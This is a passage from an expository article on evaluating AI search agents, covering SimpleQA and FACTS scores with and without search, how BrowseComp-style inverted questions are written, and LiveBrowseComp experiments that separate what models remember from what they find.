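In the largest group, a question about John Lennon's birthplace would become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Without the name, the question is no longer a precise search query. The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of this group without search and 38% with it, a gain of only 8 points. The small gain may be partly due to weak models. All four groups then went through the closed-book filter with Gemini 2.5 Flash. So, unlike SimpleQA, Hard Tail and Wiki Multi-Doc had been filtered against search as well as memory.

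On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. On FACTS Search, they scored 83.8% and 67.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 60 points to 16. Across all 15 models in the results, the gap between best and worst fell from 61 points to 24.

Some of the narrowing may come from differences between the two sets, which contain different questions that went through different filters, so it doesn't show that search makes up for most of a model's weak recall. GPT-5 mini also declined most of the closed-book questions, so the 60 points overstate how much less it can recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on FACTS Search, with 60.0%, perhaps partly because the filter had removed the questions it could answer from memory.

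Kale's paired results still suggest that the narrowing is real. On his questions, GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 23 points without search and by 6 with it. The same two models are 40 points apart on the FACTS set without search and 10 points apart on the one with it. In both comparisons, the gap with search is about a quarter of the gap without it.

### Whether closed-book tests are still worth running

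Developers disagree about which kind of SimpleQA score to publish. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked the team behind the GLM models to remove the SimpleQA scores it had obtained with retrieval or to print the closed-book scores beside them. The user argued that nearly all models get about the same score with retrieval. The GLM team agreed that OpenAI had designed SimpleQA to test a model's own knowledge, but said it was also a good web test because its answers are so reliable. The team added that OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, had used the benchmark this way.

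SimpleQA with search works as a basic check, since a score of 60% would point to a broken search tool or a model that cannot use one. But it is a poor way to rank good systems. Printing both scores, as the user asked, would prevent the kind of confusion that R1-0528's two figures can cause.

Closed-book tests can also mislead the many people who now use models that can search. In Braintrust's experiment, the closed-book ranking did not predict the ranking with search. If obscure facts take up parameters, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues, a developer that pursues a high closed-book score may end up with a larger and more expensive model than its users need, since a small model with search can look up facts such as the date of a gold record.

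Search is not always available, however. A phone may have no signal, and a hospital or law firm may not allow queries to leave its network. Search also costs money and takes time. In March 2025, OpenAI charged at least $30 per thousand search queries with GPT-4o, so one search for each SimpleQA question would cost about $130. In Braintrust's runs with You.com, the average cost per question, including the model, ranged from 1.6 to 7.5 cents, and GPT-5.6 Terra took almost nine seconds to answer.

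A model with good recall can avoid some of this expense if it can tell when it already knows the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* reports 98.5–99.5% accuracy without search on questions within the models' knowledge, so searching could barely improve accuracy there. In Kale's test, when GPT-5 mini had search available and chose not to use it, 94.3% of its answers were correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 78.6%, which suggests that it skipped many searches it needed.

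Recall also helps a model to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of search agents' queries on BrowseComp drew on what the model already knew. A model that can think of a likely candidate can search for that name directly. Recall may help with reading as well. The small models in *NanoKnow* answered more accurately from a supplied passage when the answer had also appeared in their training data. Neither result shows that a separate closed-book benchmark is needed, since scores on a test with search already include whatever recall contributes. But they suggest that an agent with poor recall may struggle when the question doesn't supply the search terms.

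Closed-book runs are most needed as a control. *CMASS* (2026), a suite for evaluating search agents, reports results for an agent called Sol on HotpotQA, an older set of questions that require combining facts from more than one document. Sol answered 94.6% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 89.7% without it. Retrieval added only about five points to its accuracy, which the first score alone could not show. The closed-book score does not show whether Sol had memorised the questions or worked out the answers from general knowledge. An evaluator can run this control by repeating the search test with the tools off, without a separate recall benchmark.

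## Writing questions that one search does not answer

OpenAI's trainers wrote SimpleQA without checking how hard its answers were to look up, but they had to check this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that the company released in April 2025. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the trainers confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of deep research, OpenAI's agent for long web investigations, all failed each question. They also ran five different Google searches and made sure the answer did not appear on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. The answers are short and fixed, so they are as easy to grade as SimpleQA's.

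SimpleQA kept a question if at least one of four models got it wrong from memory, whereas BrowseComp kept one only if every system tested failed, including two that could search the web. If one query and one page had been enough, GPT-4o with browsing would probably have found the answer, and the trainer would have had to revise the question. However, the filter shows only that a question was hard for the search engine and the systems of early 2025. A page published later could bring all the clues together, and a later model may search better.

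### Starting from the answer

The trainers wrote what OpenAI calls inverted questions. They started with a fact and then built a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify", usually by combining several characteristics that each fit a great many things. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, copied this method for the Chinese web and describe their own version in detail:

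1. The writer picks a short, objective and fairly obscure fact, such as a name, a date or a title.
2. The writer describes it through conditions of time, place or category, usually combining at least two kinds, without naming it.
3. The writer tries three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revises the question if the answer appears on any first page.
4. The writer gives the question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search on, and makes it harder if both find the answer easily.
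5. The writer records at least one authoritative page that links the clues to the answer.

One of the finished questions asks for a well-known television drama. The actress in the second female role entered show business in 1993, the lead actress's current husband comes from Huzhou in Zhejiang province, and the lead actor performed on the Spring Festival Gala, state television's New Year show, "six years later". The answer is *Love of Parents*. None of these clues makes a good search query, because many actresses started work in 1993 and few pages about dramas mention where the cast's husbands come from. Someone who already has the title can check it with a cast list and a few biographies. (The husband clue is a weak one, since it would stop being true if the actress remarried.)

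The ten annotators wrote 480 questions this way, then tried to answer one another's using search engines but no language models. They found 76 of the answers within ten minutes, so about one question in six was fairly easy, even though its writer had already tested it on three search engines and two models. Writers may be poor judges of how hard their own questions are because they already know where the answer is.

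### How many clues make an answer unique

An inverted question can have more than one right answer without its writer noticing. The writer checks the clues against the intended answer, which they always fit, but cannot check them against every other possible answer.

Suppose the answer is one of 100,000 novelists, and each clue is true of one novelist in ten. One clue might be that she grew up in a port, and another that she published her first book after the age of fifty. If the clues are independent, k of them will fit about λ = 100,000 × (1/10)ᵏ other novelists, and the chance that no other novelist fits is about e^(−λ).

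| Clues | Other novelists expected to fit (λ) | Chance that the answer is unique |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 99% |

Even five specific-sounding clues leave one other match on average, and the answer is unique only about 37% of the time. If a searcher finds another novelist who fits all five clues, the grader will mark the reply wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer. Adding two more clues almost removes this risk.

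Real clues are rarely independent, so a writer needs more of them than this calculation implies. If half of the novelists who fit the first five clues also fit the sixth, the sixth clue halves the number of other matches instead of dividing it by ten.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such questions have more than one valid answer. After dropping the easy questions, they gave the remaining 404 to the systems that did best on them, including OpenAI's deep research agent, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then checked by hand whether any answer that differed from the reference also met every condition. They rejected 115 questions, or 28%, because another answer fitted. This rate falls between the failure rates for five and six clues in the novelist example. The true rate may have been higher, since the check could only catch alternatives that one of the systems had found. The team acknowledges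 that it cannot fully guarantee that the 289 questions it kept have unique answers.

The check also gave a small advantage to the systems that took part. If o1 gave a valid alternative answer, the team deleted the question, which o1 would otherwise have been marked wrong on. Systems outside the check got no such help with their own valid alternatives.

### Cheap to check, costly to find

Checking a proposed novelist against seven clues takes at most seven lookups, but finding her without a name can take far more. A searcher who went through the 100,000 novelists one at a time would rule out nine in ten at the first clue and need an average of about 1.1 lookups for each wrong name. On average, the right name would come up halfway through, after more than 55,000 lookups.

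A sensible searcher would instead look for a page that already narrows the field, such as a list of novelists who first published after fifty. That leaves 10,000 candidates, and a similar list for another clue would leave 1,000. Much of the skill is in guessing which clues have such lists and in abandoning unproductive searches. A model that can name a likely novelist from memory can skip this sorting.

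The search is difficult only if each clue fits many possible answers. If one clue fit only twenty novelists and a web page listed them all, the searcher could start from that list and finish in a few minutes. The album title in the SimpleQA question about *Cry Pretty* is a strong clue of this kind. A BrowseComp writer therefore needs many weak clues instead of one strong one, although each extra clue gives the searcher another place to start.

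### Scores from 2025 to 2026

InfoQ reported that deep research solved around half of the questions at launch, far more than any other OpenAI model tested. An early version of the same agent had failed every question while the trainers were writing them, so their filter did not keep the questions too hard for long, even for the family of systems it used.

By September 2026 the leading models were answering about nine in ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, gives these scores:

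| Model | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |

OpenAI has since announced a successor to Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra's score isn't the highest on record. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a page that tracks published results, lists a score of 92.1, which the Chinese company Moonshot reported for its own model in a run of up to 500 steps.

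With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the top three models in the table are too close to rank. Each score is also the model's best at any effort setting, and that setting may cost more than a user would pay. Scores also depend on the search set-up. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of Perplexity's search in August 2026 and got 89.0%. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) controls for the set-up by giving every agent the same fixed search tool.

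BrowseComp is approaching the position that SimpleQA with search reached earlier. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 questions. If 5% of the set had a second valid answer or some other fault, that would be 63 questions, more than half the number Astra missed. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a fault rate for BrowseComp, but it is far below the 28% that Zhou and colleagues found in their drafts.

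### Searching the Chinese web

BrowseComp mainly tests whether an agent can keep producing new queries and candidate answers until one fits. Three other benchmarks also use questions that one search does not answer, but they make other parts of the work hard.

Zhou and colleagues wrote their questions in Chinese instead of translating BrowseComp. They argue that translated questions often turn into simple keyword matches, which removes the difficulty. English-language searchers can rely heavily on sites such as Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The Chinese equivalents are scattered across platforms, names are less consistent, and search engines often miss specialised pages. BrowseComp-ZH therefore tests whether an agent can work out where to search and what name is used there for what it is looking for.

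OpenAI's deep research agent had the best result in 2025, answering 42.9% of the questions correctly. Doubao's deep search mode reached 26.0% and Perplexity's research mode 22.6%. All three search repeatedly and use what they find to plan the next query. Products that searched only once did much worse, with Tencent's Yuanbao at 12.2%, Kimi at 8.0% and DeepSeek's chatbot at 7.6%. These products also run on different models, so repeated searching alone doesn't explain the gap. But a single search is very unlikely to find the answer, because the question writers had already removed questions whose answers came up in their own searches.

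DeepSeek's R1 model scored 23.2% from memory but only 7.6% in the version of the chatbot that could search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode better information the model already had. The two runs differed in more than search, since the team sent questions directly to the model in one and typed them into a consumer product in the other. But the same model also lost accuracy in a more controlled test.

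### Search results that mislead

For SealQA, Pham and colleagues wrote natural-looking questions for which a search engine returns either a mixture of right and wrong answers or no right answer. Some concern two people or events that are easy to confuse, some have answers that change from year to year, and a few rest on a false premise. In SealQA, unlike in BrowseComp, the agent finds plenty of material at once and has to decide what to believe.

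The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. The researchers ran each candidate question 10 to 15 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the small versions of both, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with and without browsing, and kept it only if every attempt failed. Seal-Hard, a wider set of 254 questions, adds difficult ones that did not meet this standard. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
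|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

The zeros for the GPT-4.1 models result from how the team chose the questions. The two GPT-5 models came out after SealQA was public, so their scores may be inflated by answers they saw in training or found online. Those scores still fit the pattern from easier benchmarks, in which search brings a small model's score close to a large one's.

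R1 lost half its accuracy on Seal-Hard when the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt. The losses were on older facts, with accuracy falling from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change but rising slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on fast-changing ones. This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation, since R1 could have learned an old fact in training and then answered from the search results instead. SealQA's questions are meant to produce misleading results, though, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how everyday searches affect accuracy.

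Pham and colleagues also tested how well a model answers when it is given the right page. When they gave GPT-4.1 only a document that supported the right answer, its accuracy on Seal-Hard rose from 20.5% to 48.0%. It still failed on about half of the questions because it misread the page or reasoned badly about it, and a better search engine would not prevent those failures.

A third set, LongSeal, tests whether a model can pick out one useful document from among distractors, which look relevant but don't help. The model is given the documents and does no searching itself. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of questions correctly with 12 distractors and 3.9% with 30. The newer GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

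People find these questions hard too. Five researchers who had not helped write SealQA tried 50 of the Seal-Hard questions, with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes for each. They averaged 38.8%, and the best of them got 64.0%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in that comparison, got 28.0%. The researchers then received five pages for each question, one of which had the answer, and their average rose to only 50.4%.

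More reasoning effort did not reliably help the models. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high effort. Pham and colleagues suspect that reasoning at length over bad search results makes a model more likely to be misled by them. But Seal-0 has only 111 questions, so those scores are 13, 19 and 16 correct answers, and the drop from medium to high effort could be chance.

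### Questions with a list for an answer

A question whose five loose clues fit two novelists is a bad BrowseComp question, but it becomes a good question if it asks for every novelist who fits. Most of the 900 tasks in Google's *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) require complete lists. One task is to list all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

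Many of the tasks name their source, as this one does, so finding the right website may take a single query. The work is in collecting the data, applying every condition, removing duplicates, and knowing when to stop. A BrowseComp agent can stop once a candidate fits every clue, but an agent making a list has no such signal. When a search finds no more items, there may be none left, or the agent may not have looked in the right place.

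The scoring has to account for both missing and wrong items. *Precision* is the share of the listed items that are right, and *completeness* is the share of the right items that the agent listed. (Gupta and colleagues call completeness "recall", a standard term in information retrieval that is unrelated to a model's memory.) F1 is again a harmonic mean, here of precision and completeness. If there are ten right answers and an agent lists eight of them along with two wrong ones, precision, completeness and F1 are all 80%. The list is still not *fully correct*, which requires every right item and no wrong ones.

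Gemini Deep Research Agent ranked first, with an average F1 of 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3% included everything required but also something wrong, 9.9% contained nothing right, and the remaining 13.7% or so were incomplete. GPT-5 Pro was statistically tied on fully correct answers, at 65.2%, but 14.1% of its answers contained nothing right. Google made both the benchmark and the top-ranked agent, and it owns Kaggle, which ran the evaluation.

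A score for the final list does not show why an agent failed. In one task, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it could not open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent came across the same data, kept searching elsewhere, and got part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro failed partly because of its tools and partly because it stopped searching.

### Are these puzzles like real questions?

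Few people search for a drama by giving the home town of the lead actress's husband. Gupta and colleagues object more broadly that many existing benchmarks are either saturated or too contrived to represent what users need. They also argue that single-answer tests reward finding one hidden item, while many real tasks require thorough coverage.

OpenAI acknowledges that BrowseComp does not cover everything that users ask. According to InfoQ, the company compares the benchmark to programming competitions, which it calls an "incomplete but useful" test of coding agents. Contest problems are artificial, as BrowseComp's questions are, but someone who can solve them has a skill that programmers need. OpenAI argues that BrowseComp similarly measures persistence and creativity in finding information.

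Some real questions, like BrowseComp's, give several loose facts about a thing and ask for its name. People try to identify a film from a few remembered scenes, or a paper from its rough date and one of its findings. But their clues may be wrong, and the thing they remember may not exist. In BrowseComp, every clue is true and every question has an answer, so an agent never has to question the clues or report that nothing fits.

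The comparison with programming contests also holds only if skill at one kind of search carries over to others, and the evidence for that is mixed. Claude 4.5 Opus was only about ten points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the single-answer questions in Google's FACTS Search. On DeepSearchQA, Claude got 24.0% of the answers fully correct, compared with 56.6% for Gemini, and half of Claude's answers contained nothing right. Differences in the tools each model received may explain part of this gap. Still, a buyer who wanted complete lists and had looked only at FACTS Search would have expected a much smaller gap.

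## Separating what the model remembered from what it found

An agent can run thirty searches on a BrowseComp question and still answer it from memory. OpenAI's trainers checked that the models of early 2025 failed each question, but that is weak evidence of what a 2026 model remembers. Fan and colleagues, who published the LiveBrowseComp benchmark in May 2026, ran four experiments to measure how much memory contributes. They first took away the tools, then the documents that support the answers. Next they traced where the agents' queries came from, and finally they asked about facts too recent for the models to have learned. An evaluator could follow the same order, since the closed-book run takes the fewest resources and a new set of questions takes the most.

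### Removing the tools

Fan and colleagues gave each model four attempts at every question. *Pass@4* is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once, and *avg@4* is its average accuracy over all four attempts. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, had a closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp. Its avg@4 would also be 44.5% if it got the same questions right every time, but 11.1% if it got each of them right only once. Pass@4 is therefore a generous measure of recall, especially here because the closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain.

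An evaluator also has to use the same measure for both runs. With tools, MiniMax scored 73.0% by pass@4 and 60.4% by avg@4. Its gain from tools is 28.5 points if both scores are pass@4, but subtracting the closed-book pass@4 score from the avg@4 score with tools would give 15.9 points.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had nearly the same total as MiniMax, 69.8% compared with 73.0%, but it started from 20.4% and gained 49.4 points, so the similar totals don't mean that the two models search equally well. The raw gains exaggerate the difference, because MiniMax missed fewer questions closed-book and had less room to improve. As a share of those misses, DeepSeek's gain is 62% and MiniMax's is 51%, a gap of 11 points instead of 21.

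Even this comparison may overstate DeepSeek's gain from tools, because the researchers switched off its thinking (the text a model writes before it answers) for the closed-book run. Calderon and colleagues found that such text cuts recall failures by more than half, so DeepSeek might have recalled more than 20.4% of the answers with thinking on.

Across six models and four benchmarks, closed-book pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest score from Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. But two of the four benchmarks test more than search. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions that a model can often answer by reasoning, so, as expected, tools added only 5.8 points for MiniMax there.

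Other teams have found almost no closed-book success on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that its model had no usable knowledge of the answers, even when asked for a best guess. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) got scores close to zero for almost all of the 12 systems they tested, and concluded that the material is too recent for current models to know. MiniMax's 44.5% on the same questions contradicts that explanation. The systems in *DeepStress* ran on small models, such as GPT-5 nano and open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which recall less. A near-zero closed-book score for one model therefore doesn't show that other models can't recall the answers.

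MiniMax's score is odd for the opposite reason. With 230 billion parameters, it is the smallest of the open-weight models that Fan and colleagues tested, yet it answered almost twice as many questions from memory as models three to seven times its size. Broad general knowledge is unlikely to explain this. Some of the questions or their answers may have been in MiniMax's training data, but a closed-book run can't be used to tell whether a correct answer came from that exposure or from ordinary knowledge of the facts.

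Some researchers use closed-book results to choose their questions or models. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes a way to train search agents, keeps a practice question only if a model without tools fails it on every one of several attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly fails a single attempt 80% of the time but fails four in a row only 41% of the time. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), one model collects evidence and another writes the answer. Without any evidence, DeepSeek matched the reference answer on 36.7% of 3,869 questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.6%, so the team had Qwen write the answers. That choice reduces the effect of memory but does not remove it.

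### Is a bigger tool gain better?

*REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reported a similar comparison three months before LiveBrowseComp. The team trained a search agent with 30 billion parameters and tested it and its rivals with and without tools. Their agent had the lowest score without tools but improved substantially with them, reaching 42.1% on BrowseComp. Several strong rivals kept a fair part of their accuracy without tools. The team concluded that the gain from tools is a better indicator of search ability than the final score.

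A low closed-book score is weak evidence that a model searches well. Chu and colleagues interpret their agent's low score as a sign that it relies less on memorised facts, but a 30-billion-parameter model has fewer memorised facts to rely on than rivals many times its size. Its score therefore also had more room to rise with tools.

*REDSearcher* does not independently confirm the LiveBrowseComp results either, because Huiming Fan, Xiao Wang and Ming Liu worked on both papers, and the LiveBrowseComp experiments run on the REDSearcher scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and limits its steps. The team also had its own agent, which looks better by this measure than by final accuracy.

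### Answers lost through searching

Tool gain is a net figure, so it does not show how many right answers an agent lost by searching. To count them, an evaluator sorts the questions by whether the model answered correctly closed-book and whether it answered correctly with tools. Fan and colleagues give only totals, so the counts below are invented for two agents whose totals match MiniMax's scores. Each agent answers 445 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book and 730 with tools.

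| Agent and closed-book result | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, right closed-book | 445 | 0 |
| Agent A, wrong closed-book | 285 | 270 |
| Agent B, right closed-book | 345 | 100 |
| Agent B, wrong closed-book | 385 | 170 |

Both agents have a tool gain of 28.5 points. With browsing, Agent A correctly answered 51% of the questions it had missed without browsing, and it still got right all the questions it had answered correctly before. Agent B is the better searcher. It correctly answered 69% of the questions it had missed, but it got wrong 22% of those it had answered correctly without browsing. Agent A would benefit from better searches, and Agent B from better decisions about when to abandon its original answer.

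In real results, gains and losses can cancel out completely. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions with passages that contained the answer. They ran the test with and without the model's own earlier, confident wrong answer in the conversation. When the wrong answer was included, Qwen3.5 lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Nemotron lost 102 and gained 18 out of 523, a fall of 16.1 percentage points.

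Qwen3.5's twenty changes may be partly due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An evaluator can check this by running the closed-book test twice and comparing the results for each question. If 4% of right answers turn wrong in the second run, a similar percentage turning wrong with the tools on is not evidence that searching did harm.

### Removing the supporting documents

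Taking away a model's tools shows what it can answer without searching, but not what it does with its own answer when it searches and finds no support for it. To test this, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the documents that support each answer. They removed every supporting document and left the irrelevant ones and those that only looked useful. The agents could search as usual but could not find evidence for the right answer. The table shows pass@4 in percent.

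| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The researchers think a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer, but the near misses led these agents to abandon answers they already had. The researchers call the underlying behavior *intrinsic knowledge dependence*, meaning that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess.

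The same numbers are also what a cautious agent would produce. Suppose a model has a guess that is 30% likely to be right. It expects a search to turn up support 90% of the time if the guess is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. When it searches and finds nothing, the chance that the guess is right falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

Dropping the guess is then sensible. The agents could not have known that someone had removed the evidence, and with an intact document set, the lack of support would have been a good reason to doubt the guess.

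The instructions also widened the gap between the two scores. In the closed-book test, the model had to commit to its best guess. With search, the default prompt told it to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation, and the grader marked a reply with no answer as wrong. A model that followed both prompts could lose most of its closed-book score even if it believed none of the misleading documents. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two Kimi models had a different search prompt and their scores fell lowest.

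The experiment scored only accuracy, so it does not show how many of the lost answers became wrong answers and how many became abstentions. Two later experiments counted these separately, though with other models. Pagadala and colleagues gave their four models passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma abstained in 57.8% of its replies, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss in 31.9% and Nemotron in 0.6%. Without passages, Gemma abstained in 8.5% and Qwen3.5 in 2.0%. The two conditions are not strictly comparable, because all the runs without passages included a wrong earlier answer and only some of the runs with passages did. Still, the rise is large enough to suggest that unhelpful documents make some models more cautious.

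This result only partly supports the cautious reading. The researchers used only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so the answers it dropped were wrong. We don't know how often the same models would drop a right answer.

Rousseau and colleagues controlled what the agents read by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote a document for each query. When every document was off topic, Search-R1, a small model trained specifically to search, gave wrong answers in 79.2% of runs, up from 19.5% with good documents. The GPT-5 nano and mini models instead mostly abstained at low reasoning effort, and at high effort they mostly kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 tool calls. An accuracy score would count wrong answers, abstentions and runs that reached the limit equally as failures.

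Each reading is therefore true of some models. To tell which applies to a given agent, an evaluator who removes the supporting documents should count abstentions and exhausted budgets separately from wrong answers, and give the same instruction about guessing in the runs with and without those documents.

### Tracing the queries

A log of the agent's searches shows more directly how it uses what it knows. Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They counted a query as originating with the model if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and with retrieval if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries originated with the model, and the share rose above 60% in the later rounds, even though the agent had gathered more leads to follow by then.

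They also checked whether agents used supporting evidence once they had it. A retrieval counted as used if the evidence turned up in the model's reasoning or its final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were low:

- DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2% of its supporting retrievals.
- Kimi K2.5 used 31.5%.
- MiniMax M2.5 used 30.8%.
- GLM 5.1 used 24.7%.

Neither measure shows that the model could have answered from memory. An agent that cannot identify the novelist a question describes may search for ten novelists by name, and all ten queries come from the model. The three-round limit also excludes an agent that notes a page and returns to it later.

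A different count makes the agents look much better at using evidence. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus and recorded whether each one ever retrieved a *gold document*, one sufficient to work out the answer. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest.

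The two results are compatible because one is measured per retrieval and the other per question. An agent that comes across supporting evidence three times and uses it once has a usage rate of 33%, but it may still answer the question correctly. Counting by question is more useful for finding out why answers are wrong. In five of Liu and Zhu's six agents, more than half of the failures came from runs that never retrieved a gold document, so better queries would help most. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved a gold document in 52.0% of its failures, which points to problems with its reading or reasoning.

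The 2.2% figure shows that the agent was rarely right without having found the document, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for memory. An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and will then probably retrieve the document too, so its success counts as a success of retrieval. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge in them.

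The logs don't show whether an agent failed to open the right page or opened it and misread it. To test this, Pagadala and colleagues put a gold page at the top of the agent's first search results. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers instead gave the model the decisive passage itself, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an uninformative passage. Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer. These tests covered only about 25 questions per model, so the percentages are rough, but they identify three separate faults that all look like ignoring the evidence.

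### Asking about something new

Tracing shows that memory influences the search, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would do without memory. To measure that, the evaluator needs questions whose answers the model cannot have learned. LiveBrowseComp has 335 such questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the set.

The writers took these facts from databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They left out anything widely reported because developers may add major news to a model soon after it breaks. One question describes a short film by the names of its two production companies, its theme of diaspora, and the fact that its director also played the lead. The film, *Where do I go from Here?*, came out in March 2026.

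Verifiers then confirmed the evidence and checked whether any other answers proposed by four models were also valid. They searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found replacements for all of them. Finally, three other people tried to solve each question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Closed-book, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, as the table shows (avg@4, in percent).

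| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
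| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The abstract of the paper puts the drops at 25 to 40 points, but in its own table they run from 13.8 to 35.8.

Fan and colleagues attribute the drops to models no longer being able to answer from memory, and they have a good argument against the alternative explanation that the new questions are harder. People who had not helped write the questions tried some from each benchmark. They could search the web and had to work for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions.

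Questions that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for agents. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly. The models that remembered the most answers also did not clearly have the largest drops in score. MiniMax answered 44.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and its score fell by 32.4 points, while Kimi K2.5 answered only 19.7% and its score fell by 30.1 points.

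DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop is hard to explain by lost recall alone. Its average closed-book accuracy on BrowseComp cannot have been higher than its pass@4 of 20.4%. To average 61.4% with tools, it must therefore have found at least 51.5% of the answers it could not recall:

(61.4 − 20.4) ÷ (100 − 20.4) = 51.5%

If DeepSeek had searched equally well on the new questions, it would have scored at least 51.5% on LiveBrowseComp instead of 38.3%. Lost recall could explain the whole drop only if DeepSeek had recalled about 37% of BrowseComp's answers. That is possible, because the closed-book run had thinking turned off and may have understated its recall, but the correction would be large. Partial knowledge may account for some of the remaining gap. A model that cannot name the answer may still have enough background information to search for the right festival or journal, but it has less of this information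 for events of the past three months.

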